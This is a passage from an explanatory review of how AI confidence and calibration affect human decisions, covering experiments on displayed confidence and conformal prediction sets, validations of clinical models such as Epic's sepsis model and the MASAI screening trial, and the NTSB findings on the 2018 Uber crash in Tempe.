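Correcting the model's probabilities may not affect people's behaviour. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed rain forecasts to 150 online workers and loan repayment predictions to 175 others. Recalibration cut the rain model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's trust and decisions hardly changed.

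Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities for the way people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the paper's formula and settings, 90% feels like 79% and 10% feels like 17%. The adjusted system therefore displays a real probability of 79% as a little over 90%. People's decisions followed these adjusted figures more closely than the calibrated ones. This shows that people relied more on the adjusted figures, but it can't show whether they made better decisions, because the rain task had no right answer.

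### Why overstated confidence can help

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately exaggerated the confidence shown to participants, who answered yes-or-no questions about paintings, city photos, sarcasm and incomes. The advice was presented as an AI's but was the average answer of earlier participants, and its original confidence was roughly calibrated. The table shows the results before any exaggeration.

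| Task | People alone | Advice alone | People after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |

People would have done better on every task by copying the advice, but about half of the time they did not adjust their answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the same reluctance to follow advice. Its participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answers of an AI that they knew was right about 76% of the time. Each additional point of confidence in their own answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%.

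Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model of how people respond to advice and used it to choose two numbers, α and β, in a formula for the displayed confidence:

log-odds displayed = α × original log-odds + β

The recommended answer stays the same, but a positive β keeps the displayed confidence well away from 50%. With α = 1 and β = 1, it never falls below 73%. In a new experiment with 50 people per task, on average half of whom saw exaggerated confidence, accuracy improved on nearly all tasks. Among British participants, the exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on the art task and 1.7 points on the cities task.

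An overconfident display can offset a doctor's tendency to give an AI's evidence too little weight. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of disease, and an AI with independent evidence estimates 80%. Adding the log-odds gives a 63% chance of disease. A doctor who gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight arrives at 46% and sends the patient home. If the AI displays 94% instead of 80%, its log-odds double, and the same doctor arrives at the correct 63%.

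The exaggeration does harm if the doctor gives the AI full weight. Suppose this doctor has good reason to think the patient has a 15% chance of disease. The correct combined chance is 41%, but with the exaggerated figure the doctor arrives at 74%. One display cannot suit both doctors, and either may weigh the AI differently after learning how it behaves.

The results of Li and colleagues differ from those of Vodrahalli and colleagues partly because Li's AI was barely better than the participants. People who saw its correct confidence reached an accuracy of about 77%, compared with the AI's 70%, so their own judgment improved on the AI's advice, and deferring too often made them less accurate. In Vodrahalli's art task, people mostly made good advice worse, so anything that increased reliance was likely to help. Vodrahalli and colleagues also told participants that the advice was about 80%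 accurate, when on art it was 90%. Some of the exaggeration in the displayed confidence may have corrected this understatement.

None of this makes an accidentally overconfident model useful, because the adjustment starts from roughly correct confidence and corrects for a measured human habit. A model that becomes overconfident on scans from a new hospital exaggerates its confidence most in the cases where people should be most cautious about relying on it. The system therefore still needs calibrated confidence internally, even if it is better to display a different figure. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their method is not ready for practical use and can mislead people. They tested no experts and did not examine how people adapt over time.

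### Showing a set of answers

A system can also show uncertainty by listing several possible answers, as conformal prediction does. The list is usually longer when the model's confidence is lower.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people received no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. The lists of three and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally often. The main experiment had 450 participants, 50 for each combination of task and display. The last two columns show how much conformal sets improved accuracy, measured in standard deviations.

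| Task | Model's first answer right | Average set size | Improvement over no help | Improvement over three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photos, shown for 0.22 seconds | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in online comments | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of names in sentences | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

People benefited most when the set contained a single answer. On the emotion task, they were right only 59.1% of the time with conformal sets, less often than the model's first answer was. On objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, the sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help. The trial did not compare the sets with a single answer and a calibrated probability, so it does not show that sets are the better way to express uncertainty.

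In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 participants labelled photos using a list of 1,000 categories. They had either no help or one of three kinds of advice: the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set. Some displays included probabilities. On ordinary photos, the sets were no better than the other two kinds of advice and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on photos that the researchers had corrupted with blur, snow or frost, where the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated. The sets could also be too long to use, with more than 60 labels for about 5% of ordinary photos.

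Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain why the value of a prediction set is hard to establish. Someone who has a calibrated probability and no other information can calculate the best action. A set does not show which of its members are likelier, so there is no single best way to use it. It suits a cautious person, who can treat every answer in the set as possible and choose the action whose worst result is least bad.

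The answers missing from a set may matter more than those in it. In the earlier skin lesion example, a set containing only "mole" would satisfy a 90% guarantee, even though 9% of the lesions were melanomas, three times the hospital's threshold for treatment. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out dangerous conditions. This is risky when the guarantee holds only on average, because it does not give the chance that a particular patient is free of a particular condition.

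A doctor may also know things that are not in the model's input. Suppose a model is given only a photo and correctly assigns such lesions a 2% chance of melanoma. If the patient mentions that the lesion has doubled in size in a month, 2% is no longer the right figure for this patient. Following a calibrated probability or a prediction set alone can then lead to a worse decision than combining it with what the patient said.

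### A rational user with one wrong belief

Even a perfectly rational doctor can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct prediction. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) simulate a doctor who uses a prediction of a patient's survival to learn how well a treatment works, and then chooses a dose. The model was trained on past patients but does not take their treatment as an input, so the doctor needs a belief about what treatment those patients received to interpret its output.

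A simplified calculation with the paper's settings shows the problem:

1. The model correctly predicts that patients like this one survive 16 months on average under past treatment. The doctor knows that they would survive 4 months untreated, so the treatment added 12.
2. Past patients received 12 units of the drug on average, so each unit adds one month. But the doctor believes they received 30 units, and concludes that each adds only 0.4 months.
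3. The doctor gives 20 units instead of 10 if the higher dose adds more than 5 months. The real gain is 10 months, but the doctor estimates 4 and gives the lower dose.
4. The patient survives 14 months on average instead of 24.

Without the prediction, this doctor would have kept a correct belief about the drug and given the higher dose. In this version, the decision changes only once the doctor overestimates past doses by a factor of two. Underestimating them would make the drug look better than it is, and the doctor would still choose the higher dose.

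Calibrating the model cannot prevent this, because its prediction was already correct. The doctor was overconfident about the past doses. A doctor who was less sure of them would have attributed part of the surprisingly low prediction to lower doses rather than to a weaker drug.

The prediction also improved outcomes when the simulated doctor was wrong only about the drug's effect, by correcting that mistake. Nyberg and colleagues therefore recommend documenting the training data and teaching users about that data. Their results come from simulations with linear relationships and a single prediction, and no real doctors took part.

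### From online tasks to professional work

Online workers judging city photos differ from doctors in ways that could make a model's overconfidence more or less harmful. Doctors have training and information from the patient, so they may be better at spotting a wrong answer. They may also trust their own judgement more, and in the 2026 experiment on reliance, people who were surer of themselves adopted less of the advice that conflicted with their own judgement.

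A radiologist with a full list of scans may not have the time that participants had in these experiments. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy made participants wait ten seconds before they could submit each prediction, and low confidence in the breast cancer task led people to take longer. Conformal sets may not solve this problem, because they did not consistently speed up decisions in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues.

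Experience should help people detect overconfidence, but only if they learn the outcomes. Even with feedback on every case, a person would need about 84 cases for the gap between 80% confidence and 70% accuracy to reach two standard errors, so ten practice photos are far too few. A radiologist sees many more cases, but a missed cancer may take years to appear, and the AI's error rate is much lower than the 30% that Li and colleagues used. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which a radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

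Most of these experiments also score decisions by accuracy, which counts every error equally. Hullman and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure when some errors are more serious than others.

Participants in most of these experiments form their own answer before seeing the AI's, which gives them something to compare it with. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who only supervise a system and have to notice a problem without being asked for a judgement, like the safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash of an automated car in Tempe, Arizona.

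## Studies of clinical models in use

Hospitals already use risk models and image-reading systems on real patients. Researchers study these systems in three main ways, and each can show something different about harm.

External validation tests a model on patients whose data were not used to develop it and compares its predictions with their outcomes. It measures how well the model ranks patients by risk and how well it is calibrated, and it estimates the net benefit a hospital could expect at a given threshold. It cannot show whether the model helped or harmed anyone, because it does not compare patients treated with and without the model.

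A **before-and-after study** compares outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a system. The results reflect how staff respond to the system, but other changes over the same period may also affect them. Suppose 15 of 100 patients with sepsis die in the year before a hospital introduces an alert. The next year, 15 of 100 similar patients die, but the alert also leads doctors to recognise 50 milder cases, and one of those patients dies. Mortality among recognised cases falls from 15% to 10.7% (16 of 150), although the alert has saved nobody.

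A randomised trial assigns patients to the system or to usual care by chance, so that other changes affect both groups equally. But it tests the model, the threshold and the staff's response together. To isolate the effect of overconfidence, a trial would have to compare one model's original uncertainty estimates with corrected ones. None of the studies below did this, so in each case we have to rely on calculation and judgement to assess whether a correct estimate would have led to a better decision.

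### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the health records company Epic Systems released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the published totals give these results:

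| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 12.1% |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 5.4% |

The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Under Hoessly's two conditions, following the alerts is better than both assessing everyone and ignoring the alerts only if the risk threshold is between 5.4% and 12.1%, which means the hospital is willing to assess between about 8 and 18 patients to find one case. A hospital willing to assess more would do better to assess everyone, and one willing to assess fewer would do better to ignore the alerts.

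Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still received antibiotics in time. The other 40%, about 680 patients, got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. A perfect model could have helped them, but this one left them worse off than no model only if staff took the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient was safe. The model flagged 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

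Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's statement that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net". Epic said doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed.

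The choice of threshold explains some of the false alarms but not the missed cases, because a higher threshold would have missed even more. The threshold of 6 was also within the 5 to 8 range that Epic recommended.

The other disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The definition matters because a model trained to predict when doctors act can look accurate without giving them new information.

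### Weak ranking or miscalibration

The Michigan researchers found that both ranking and calibration were poor, but weak ranking explains most of the missed cases. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, a hospital using a model with an AUC of 0.63 would have to issue alerts for about 65% of hospitalisations to catch 80% of sepsis cases. With an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range, it would need alerts for about 34%. Recalibration would not change the order of the patients, so it could not have reduced the number of alerts needed to catch the same share of cases.

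*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the model depended on doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. The study used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and varied only which of the model's scores were counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
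| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, patients with an alert were about as likely to have sepsis as other patients, so an alert gave doctors almost no information. A calibrated version of such a score would give everyone a risk of about 5%, which would be less misleading but would not help doctors find the patients with sepsis. Kamran and colleagues' comparison is strict because it counts a test such as a blood culture as a sign of treatment, even if the doctor was not yet sure the patient had sepsis.

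The missed cases at Michigan therefore do not meet the test for harm from overconfidence. If the model had ranked patients the same way but given correct probabilities, the hospital might have chosen another threshold, but it could have missed fewer cases only by accepting many more alerts.

Later studies suggest that Michigan's results were not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three studies of the model's first version and found an AUC of 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Patients at such hospitals may resemble sepsis patients without having sepsis.

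### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis model that each hospital system trains on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. At every site, it ranked patients better than the first version, whose AUCs on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

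| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

A hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have missed more than 40% of cases. The cause would be miscalibration if staff read the score as a probability, or a badly chosen threshold if they use it only to rank patients. Local data would fix either problem, and each site in the study could find its own threshold.

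Epic advises ignoring its sepsis model's scores from the first hour if the patient has not yet had a blood count, because they are too erratic to use. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a count. Including them as missed cases lowers the share of sepsis cases the model caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. Ignoring unreliable scores is better than acting on them, but it helps these patients only if clinicians are watching for sepsis without relying on the model.

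In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system but hid the scores from clinicians, so the test could not affect patients. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. At a threshold of 9, under the definition used in training, the model flagged 21% of 198,494 visits and caught 82% of the cases, typically 3.4 hours in advance. About one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

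Calibration was still relatively poor for this definition, with an ECE of 0.05 when only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. Even at the highest thresholds, fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis, so anyone who read a score of 80 as an 80% risk would have greatly overestimated it. The model had a positive net benefit only at low thresholds, where the measure gives little weight to false alarms.

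None of this shows whether patients do better. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts from Epic's first model began. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes and may have counted more mild cases after the change, as in the example at the start of this section. A small, single-centre randomised study found that patients spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff received Epic's score. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using the first model in August 2025, while 95 had the second.

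### Two scores for heart disease

Epic's first model ranks patients poorly, which makes the effect of its miscalibration hard to isolate. The effect is easier to see in two risk scores that rank patients almost equally well. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a validation of both scores on two million patients in the United Kingdom. Each score estimates a patient's chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years, and doctors traditionally considered treatment when it reached 20%.

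| Score | AUC | Men aged 35 to 74 above the threshold, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NICE Framingham | 0.776 | 206 |
| QRISK2-2011 | 0.771 | 110 |

QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC but would have selected 96 more men per 1,000 than QRISK2. This case meets the attribution test, at least in theory, because with the same ranking and correct probabilities, NICE Framingham would have selected fewer men, leaving out those whose risk was below the threshold. The validation did not track what happened to men treated because their risk was overestimated.

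A model can overestimate a patient's risk without understating its uncertainty. Suppose a man's stated risk of disease is 20% and his true risk is 12%. He will most likely stay healthy, but the score gives this an 80% chance instead of 88%. The score is underconfident about the most likely outcome, yet it leads to unnecessary treatment. Calling every miscalibrated risk "overconfident" would hide the difference between overestimating risk and understating uncertainty.

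Van Calster and colleagues also give an example closer to overconfidence. Researchers built a model for blocked coronary arteries on 5,677 patients at 18 centres and tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its estimates were too high overall and also too extreme. The calibration slope, which measures how fast the real log-odds rise with the stated ones, was 0.63, so the stated log-odds were about 1.6 times too spread out. Refitting the model improved its calibration in Innsbruck. In the testicular cancer example, estimates that were too extreme led to worse decisions than a default policy.

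### One radiologist or two

A mistaken score does less damage if a person still looks at every case. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this arrangement in breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each exam a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how exams with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of exams in the AI group went to one radiologist.

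*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when AI was used and 5.0 when it was not, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Radiologists did 44.2% less reading with AI.

The final results concern interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening exam and before the next one is due. Their number is the closest thing to a count of the cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without (93 cancers). The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but the decrease could be due to chance.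 Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is not enough to tell which are which.

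MASAI is the strongest evidence in this section that a system can safely use its own estimates to divide up work, but it provides little evidence about overconfidence. The score measured the risk of cancer, not the AI's uncertainty about that risk. The trial also tested the choice of one or two readers together with the marks on the images, so the marks may explain much of the gain. To attribute any of the 82 interval cancers to overconfidence, researchers would have to show that a wrongly low score sent the exam to a single reader and that a second reader would have seen the cancer.

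A falsely low score in MASAI removes one radiologist, while in the Dutch arrangement from the first section it can remove both. The remaining radiologist in MASAI is a weaker safeguard if he or she sees the low score and reads less carefully. Laboratory studies of clinicians suggest that this can happen, though any such effect in MASAI was not large enough to raise the interval cancer rate above the limit.

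### Systems that say they do not know

CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, learns when to rely on an AI and when to defer to clinicians. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). It learns from past patients, using the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each. It finds the ranges of scores in which the clinicians did better than the AI, and defers new cases with scores in those ranges to clinicians.

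CoDoC, which learns when to defer from an AI to a clinician, does not need the AI's confidence scores to be calibrated. If an AI is right on only 80% of the cases it scores at 0.95, and clinicians are right on 90% of them, CoDoC can learn to defer those cases to clinicians. On British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems.

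Both tests were retrospective and used decisions that clinicians had made in their ordinary work. Clinicians might read cases differently if they received only those that were hard for the AI. Like the learning-to-defer methods described earlier, CoDoC can also go wrong when new cases differ from the old ones.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego that has been used with real patients. The model uses conformal prediction to compare each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis, and labels the case "indeterminate" if it resembles neither closely enough. In tests on recorded data, it gave this label to about 20% of the time windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it.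 At a second hospital system, it raised 78% to 86% fewer false alarms than a simpler network without this check. The networks differed in other ways too, so abstention may explain only part of the reduction.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, studied what happened when two emergency departments introduced a model called COMPOSER. Nurses received the alerts and told a doctor immediately in over half of the cases. In the following five months, 9.5% of 1,152 patients with sepsis died in hospital. The researchers estimated that 11.4%, or 22 more patients, would have died without the model.

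Mortality before the change was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from a statistical forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. The improvement was significant at only one of the two departments. The researchers did not study patients without sepsis, who may have received unnecessary antibiotics. They also did not compare COMPOSER with a version that never abstains, so the study cannot show whether abstaining reduced deaths.

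It is also unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low risk score, as Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge. If neither produces an alert, a nurse cannot tell a patient who is probably fine from one whose risk the model could not reliably estimate. Abstention then prevents false alarms but does not help the patient. In the recorded data this risk seemed small, because the model typically rejected every window before sepsis for only about 1% of the patients who developed it.

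### When refusing has a price

In Thailand, Google tested a system that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports observations from 11 clinics. Before the trial, nurses sent photographs to specialists elsewhere and could wait weeks for a result. The system could return one in minutes, but it rejected images that were too dark or blurred.

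During the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics could not make their rooms dark enough for good photographs. Under the trial's rules, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another site, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images that they thought showed healthy eyes, and some discouraged patients from taking part.

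The system refused images that it could not read reliably, so the harm to patients came from caution rather than overconfidence. Lowering the quality standard would have reduced referrals but might have led to missed disease. Changing what happened after a refusal had fewer drawbacks, and Google later revised the procedure so that a specialist looked at the refused image before anyone asked the patient to travel.

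The burden of a review here depended on the distance to a hospital and the patient's income, whereas it was constant in the earlier calculations. The best threshold for refusing an image could therefore differ from one clinic to the next.

### Why recalibration can mislead

Van Calster and colleagues recommend considering an update whenever a model is poorly calibrated in a new setting. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to updating a model before finding out why it is wrong.

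In one hypothetical case, a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery works at Hospital A but is miscalibrated at Hospital B, because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently. Researchers recalibrate it for Hospital B. If Hospital B is unusual, the new version will be worse than the original at most other hospitals. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the new version will soon be worse there too.

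Knowing why a model needed an update can also make the update useful elsewhere. Family history predicts prostate cancer more strongly in ordinary clinical records than in research data, because doctors tend to note only striking cases while researchers record every affected relative. A hospital that knows this can choose the right version of a model based on how it takes family histories, without collecting new outcomes.

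Local recalibration is also difficult in small units because they see too few cases. Van Calster and colleagues suggest at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. Swaminathan and colleagues note that about 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. A unit that sees 20 sepsis cases a year would need ten years to reach 200, and its patients and treatments would change during that time. But finding the cause of miscalibration also takes time and data. A hospital should not wait for a full explanation before changing a clearly harmful threshold, and Swaminathan and colleagues do not oppose recalibration once someone has looked for the cause.

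A model in use changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of a heart attack without treatment, and treatment halves the risk. A correct model puts all of them above a treatment threshold of 15%, so doctors treat them and 100 have heart attacks instead of 200. An analyst who compares the predictions with these outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk by a factor of two, although it was right about the risk without treatment. If the hospital then recalibrates the model to predict 10% for such patients, the next 1,000 fall below the threshold and go untreated, and 200 of them have heart attacks, 100 more than if the hospital had kept the original model.

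With sepsis, the bias can go the other way. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, and their hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one, so the effect may have been small. But they note that this kind of problem has no standard solution.

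Predictions can also harm patients by becoming self-fulfilling, a problem that van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues analyse in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). Suppose two groups of 100 patients all receive an intensive treatment, and 30% survive in the first group and 60% in the second. A model predicts these rates correctly, and doctors decide to stop the treatment for anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 40%.

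| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in the first group | 30 | 10 |
| Survivors in the second group | 60 | 60 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.77 |

If only 10% of the first group survive without treatment, the model causes 20 additional deaths, yet its AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates differ more than before. Recalibration makes things worse by lowering the first group's predicted survival from 30% to 10%, which makes withholding treatment look even more reasonable.

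Good calibration also doesn't show that a model improves decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction cannot have changed the outcomes, so it was useless for the decision. A hospital that monitors only calibration might therefore reject a model that saves lives and keep one that has no effect on outcomes.

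More accurate uncertainty estimates would not have prevented the 20 deaths, because the prediction of 30% survival was correct for patients who received the treatment. The doctors needed predictions of survival both with and without treatment. A randomised trial of the model would have revealed the harm, because patients from the first group in the control arm would still have been treated, and 30% of them would have survived.

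## Accident investigations: automated vehicles

After a crash, investigators can often recover a moment-by-moment log of the objects an automated car's software detected, the path it predicted for each, and the actions it planned. They can use this log to check whether there were signs of uncertainty before the crash and whether those signs affected what the car did.

A crash report describes a single event, so it gives no failure rate or comparison group. It also usually lists the software's conclusions without their probabilities. If the log contains the wrong label "bicycle", the software may have given that label a probability of 40%, which would be an ordinary error, or 99%, which may be overconfidence.

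### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, investigated.

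The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. The table follows the log in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No |
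| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Yes |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's way.

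Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The woman's earlier positions would have shown that she was moving across the lanes, but the software treated her as a new object each time.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software was not designed to consider jaywalking as a pedestrian's possible goal. Away from a crosswalk, it could predict a crossing only from the pedestrian's observed movement, and only if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure that movement.

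### Uncertainty that the planner did not use

The label changed at least seven times in 4.4 seconds, which is a sign of uncertainty, as it is when a language model gives several different answers to the same question. The planner, the software that chose the car's actions, did not take this uncertainty into account. Each predicted path depended only on the latest label, and each change of label removed the information that could have corrected the prediction.

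Averaging over the possible labels would not have solved the problem, because they did not include a person crossing the road. Suppose that three seconds before impact the software had given a 40% chance to "vehicle", 40% to "unknown object" and 20% to "bicycle". It would have predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along the next lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. None of these paths enters the car's lane, so the estimated chance of a collision would have been zero whatever the probabilities, and planning for the most dangerous of the three would not have helped either.

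The planner could still have used the changing labels through a separate rule, such as slowing down for any object near the car's lane that the software could not identify consistently. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 m from the point of collision. Braking at 2.7 m/s² from there would have stopped it in time, and Uber allowed up to 7 m/s².

### One second without braking

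At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted a collision that it could not prevent within its braking limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in such an emergency. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. Uber added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

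The delay therefore came from too little confidence in the software's alarms, not too much. It also deferred to the operator, but the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), notes that the operator got an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, not when the delay began. At that point the software planned to slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

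The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Police tests showed that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m. Immediate full braking might therefore just have avoided the crash. But Uber also capped the build-up of braking at 5 m/s³, so braking took 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². With those limits and no delay, the car would still have hit her at about 30 mph.

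After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 m/s³, and allowed the car to brake even if it could not avoid a collision. With a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², these changes would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph. Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more false emergency braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

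### The operator and the probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. A television programme was streaming to her account at the time. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put the phone 34% of the time. She looked down again six seconds before impact and did not look up until about one second before. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

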